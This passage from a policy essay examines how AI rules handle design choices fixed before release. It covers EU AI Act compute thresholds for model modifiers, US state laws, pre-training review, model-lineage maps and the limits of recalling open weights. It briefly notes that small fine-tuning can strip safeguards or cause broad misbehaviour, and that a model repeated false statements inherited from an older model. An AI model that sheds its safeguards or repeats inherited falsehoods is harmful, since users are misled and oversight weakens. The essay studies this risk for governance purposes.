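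Correcting the next model avoids this uncertainty, as long as the developer really starts from scratch. Many new models learn partly from text that older models wrote. If GPT-4o has memorised a song's lyrics and its answers end up in the training data, a later model could learn the lyrics without seeing the original page. An order that covers only the original files would not cover this. The FTC's broader wording might, but then it could extend to every later model that learned from the first.

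## Who is responsible for choices made before a model is released

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model to summarise patients' records and finds that it overlooks facts in the long ones. If the cause is the design of the attention layers, fine-tuning can't remove it. The hospital could pay for a conversion, but nobody has yet shown that conversion repairs this kind of flaw. The developer could have chosen a different design before pretraining, but it has no contract with the hospital and may already be working on its next model.

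Most AI rules start to apply when a company releases a model or puts it to use. By then the base design is fixed, and people who adapt the model often cannot change it. Lawmakers have to decide which responsibilities stay with the original developer, which pass to people who modify the model, and whether anyone should review the design earlier.

### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act places most duties for large models on the provider, the company that develops a model (or has one developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, which it enforces through its AI Office.

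The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

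Below that level, providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply the detailed documentation, though they must still publish the weights and information about the architecture. These are the models that outsiders can most easily adapt, so the exemption may leave the people who inherit a design with less information about it.

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run, and it treats anything the same company does to the model afterwards as part of the same model. A provider should estimate the total compute before that run. If it expects to pass $10^{25}$ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it is trained, but the notification mainly covers the amount of compute. The Commission's guidelines advise providers to describe the architecture, data and expected context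 length only if they want to argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class.

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. A modifier above this threshold has to document only the changes and the new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the safety duties for the modified model, because the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

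Modifiers often don't know how much compute it took to train the original model and can't estimate it. In that case, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other model.

The guidelines also don't require providers of models released before 2 August 2025 to retrain them or make them unlearn anything where this is impossible or where, for example, recovering information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify each such case, and the models must still comply by August 2027.

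An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It doesn't seem to have changed the one-third test, which is in the guidelines, not the Act. The information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, since the Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025.

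The amendment did delay other duties that could have covered some modifiers. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, a company that adapts a model for such a use and stays below the one-third threshold has neither a model provider's duties nor those for high-risk systems.

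### Working the one-third test

Olmo 3 7B has about 7.3 billion weights, and its pretraining mix has about 6 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, which the Commission also accepts for models of this kind, pretraining took

$$6 \times (7.3 \times 10^9) \times (6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

A third of that is $8.8 \times 10^{22}$. Now suppose a company trains a LoRA adapter on 100 million tokens of example answers. LoRA needs about four operations per weight per token instead of six, so the run takes

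$$4 \times (7.3 \times 10^9) \times 10^8 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is one thirty-thousandth of the threshold. To reach it, the company would have to train the adapter on 3 trillion tokens, half as many as in the original pretraining. The Commission allows an error of 30% in such estimates, which is far too small to put the company over the threshold.

Replacing the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B took about $10^{21}$ FLOP. If the people who did it couldn't estimate Alibaba's training compute, they would use the fallback:

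$$\frac{10^{21}}{\frac{1}{3} \times 10^{23}} = 3\%$$

If the original counted as a model with systemic risk, the figure would be 0.03%. A conversion of this size could exceed a third of the original compute only if the original had used less than $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and a model that small would normally not count as general-purpose. A company can therefore change every unit that a model reads and writes without becoming its provider.

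### Whether compute measures change

Compute has practical advantages as a measure. A company can estimate it before starting work, and a small firm doesn't need expensive tests to find out whether it has new duties. A ratio also treats models of different sizes alike. Training a model with ten times the weights on the same amount of text takes ten times as much compute, but the threshold is also ten times as high.

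However, the threshold also rises with the length of the original training. If two models each have 7 billion weights, and one was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, full fine-tuning passes the threshold after 1 trillion tokens for the first and 5 trillion for the second. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model easier to disturb, so the model with the higher threshold may also be the more fragile one.

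A bigger problem with the compute threshold is that a little training can change a model a great deal. Maiwald and colleagues reversed the effect of filtering a protein model's training data with less than half a percent of its pretraining compute. Narrow fine-tuning on insecure code can make a language model misbehave on tasks unrelated to code. But a company could pass the threshold by training a model on another 2 trillion tokens of ordinary web text and only make it slightly better informed.

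The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Since the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, the European Commission could arguably decide that a dangerous modification makes someone a provider even if it uses little compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* is more restrictive. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third threshold.

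It would make sense to add a second trigger for modifications that remove a safeguard or restore an ability the provider deliberately removed, regardless of how much compute they use. This rule would be harder to apply, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. It could at first cover only deliberate changes, which modifiers can recognise without testing.

### When American rules take effect

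Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes duties to report critical safety incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company manages severe risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models before release.

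| Rule | Start date | When it affects a new model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above $10^{25}$ FLOP | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | From before pretraining, through notification of the planned compute |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | At release, through a published report, then within 15 days of a critical incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Through the company's safety framework, then within 72 hours of a critical incident |
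| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Through the safety framework and yearly audits |
| US federal framework | Announced June 2026 | Up to 30 days before release |

A safety framework can influence a model's design indirectly, since a company has to think about the risks it promised to manage. But none of the American duties in the table requires a developer to show its design to anyone outside the company before pretraining. The base model is already finished thirty days before release. Thirty days is enough time for officials to discover a dangerous ability and for the company to add a filter, but not to repeat pretraining. Even the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days to train.

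An authority can restrict a model much faster than a developer can redesign it, as events in the same month showed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

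The models were unavailable for 19 days. In that time a company can negotiate conditions or strengthen its safeguards, but it almost certainly can't pretrain a replacement. OpenAI told a German court that this takes six months. Withdrawal is therefore a good tool for an urgent danger. If the problem is in the base design, the authority can keep the model off the market, accept it with restrictions or wait for the next model.

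### Acting before the design is fixed

A regulator could ask to see the plan for a large model before pretraining starts. At that stage, reviewers can already check whether the company obtained its data lawfully and whether its filters catch the documents they should. They can also count how many tokens the tokenizer needs for the same sentence in different languages, because the tokenizer is built before the model is trained.

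They would have much more trouble judging the architecture or the data mix, whose effects even the developers can't reliably predict. A regulator that had to approve these might prefer designs that companies have used before, including flawed ones. A review that left 100,000 processors idle for a month would also cost $110 million to $220 million at the prices used earlier. A developer could avoid most of this cost by submitting the plan while it was still running small experiments. It seems reasonable to require a review of data and safeguards at that stage, but not approval of the whole design.

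Trial runs are more informative about an architecture than a review on paper. For example, briefly extending a model to long texts early in pretraining can show which designs will later handle long documents badly. Regulators or large customers could ask for the results without deciding which design is best, although the trials catch only problems that somebody thought to test for.

Checkpoints, or saved snapshots, reduce the compute needed to correct some mistakes. The largest K2-Horizon model switched to a new data mix after 7.05 of its 15.1 trillion tokens. If the second mix had been contaminated, the team could have resumed from the switch instead of starting over, saving 47% of the compute. To continue training properly, a developer also needs the optimizer's stored numbers and a record of which data came next. Checkpoints don't help with a bad tokenizer or architecture, because they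 all have the same flaw.

Keeping records takes less effort than any other precaution, and records are hard to reconstruct later. The AI Act already requires many providers to document the architecture, training process and data, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Good records would also help a court that wants to order the deletion of particular data. Compliance with the Act's publication requirement has been patchy, however. In late August 2026, soon after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

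### Tracing a model's ancestry

A developer's own records may not be enough, because models increasingly learn from other models. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing a graph of everything that went into a model. Each point is a dataset, website, benchmark, model or online AI service, and each arrow shows how one influenced another. The paper distinguishes 13 kinds of influence, such as training on a dataset, generating data with a model, filtering data with a model and adapting another model's weights.

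Researchers drew maps by hand for 15 families of models and found 2,778 connections, some of which led back nine steps. The map for Olmo 3 alone has 681 points and 1,357 connections. Such a map could help a developer find the source of a problem. In one of their examples, Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on false statements that Claude 3 had produced, and the new model then repeated them. A developer that found the same error in a third model could look for a common ancestor.

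The maps depend on what developers disclose, so a missing arrow doesn't prove there was no influence. Hong and colleagues also leave out the reuse of architectures because they see too little evidence that it affects a model's outputs. Experiments by Bertsch and colleagues provide evidence that it does, at least for long texts. Without this kind of connection, a map of Olmo 3 can't show that the model took its rescaling of queries and keys from Olmo 2. The 13 kinds of connection don't include the reuse of a tokenizer either. Adding both would make the maps much more useful for tracing early design choices, and would take little work because developers of open-weight models usually disclose their architectures and tokenizers.

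The EU's compute rules also have a gap when one model is trained to imitate another. The new model's provider doesn't have to count the compute used to train the original, even though the new model may inherit the original's errors and hidden traits.

### Why released weights can't be recalled

The Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market. If the model runs only on the provider's own computers, the provider can comply by switching it off. If the model is open-weight, the provider can delete the official download and stop offering the model as a service, but copies on other people's computers keep working because they don't need a connection to the provider. People may also have merged the weights into new models or changed them enough that a search for the original file wouldn't find them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, cite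 a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

Once a model's weights are public, nobody has to install a corrected version, and people who want to misuse the model have a reason to keep the old one. A company that keeps the weights private at first can still release them later, but it can't recall them after release. This is a good reason to test the model thoroughly beforehand, including how little fine-tuning it takes to remove the safeguards.

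Still, the people most affected by a bad design also gain the most from having the weights. Most of the conversions described earlier were possible because researchers could download a model and replace its parts, though copies that nobody repairs can keep a flaw permanently. With a closed model, a customer has to wait for the developer to fix the tokenizer. In July 2026 a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights also strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in.

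Requiring every developer to be fully open could backfire, though. In an economic model by Xu and colleagues, a developer may charge a low fee at first so that customers gain experience with its model and stay. Full openness can make a rival so easy to adopt that the developer no longer expects to keep its customers. It then raises its fee, and customers may invest less in adapting the model. This result is theoretical, and it can disappear if customers' experience carries over to rival models. The case for releasing the weights is strong when a model has no severe risks, but the case for delay grows with the harm that an uncorrected copy could do.

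### Gains made after pretraining

Rules that focus on pretraining may miss much of what makes a model dangerous. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws built around training scale would become less effective if companies found other ways to improve their models. Caputo's evidence that larger pretraining runs were reaching a limit is out of date, since companies have gone on to train on even larger clusters, but the concern about other sources of progress has held up better.

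*Position* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three such sources. A model can use more computation while answering, for instance by combining many attempts. One such technique let a Qwen model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini. A model can also use tools. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw. And a government could give a model classified data that its developer didn't have when testing it.

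The EU's $10^{25}$ threshold covers some later improvements because it includes the computation used for pretraining, post-training and generating private training data. It doesn't include the computation used to answer users or the tools they connect. Goemans and colleagues therefore want to keep the rules on models and add monitoring after release, along with rules for companies, agents and cloud services.

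Base designs are still worth examining early, though the objection to relying on pretraining rules alone is strong. Later improvements can make up for some flaws in the base model. Step-by-step reasoning let Qwen spell words whose letters its tokenizer had obscured, and with a search tool, a model may not need to read a whole archive at once. But each workaround takes time or computation whenever someone uses the model, and the people who bear that burden are usually not the ones who chose the design.
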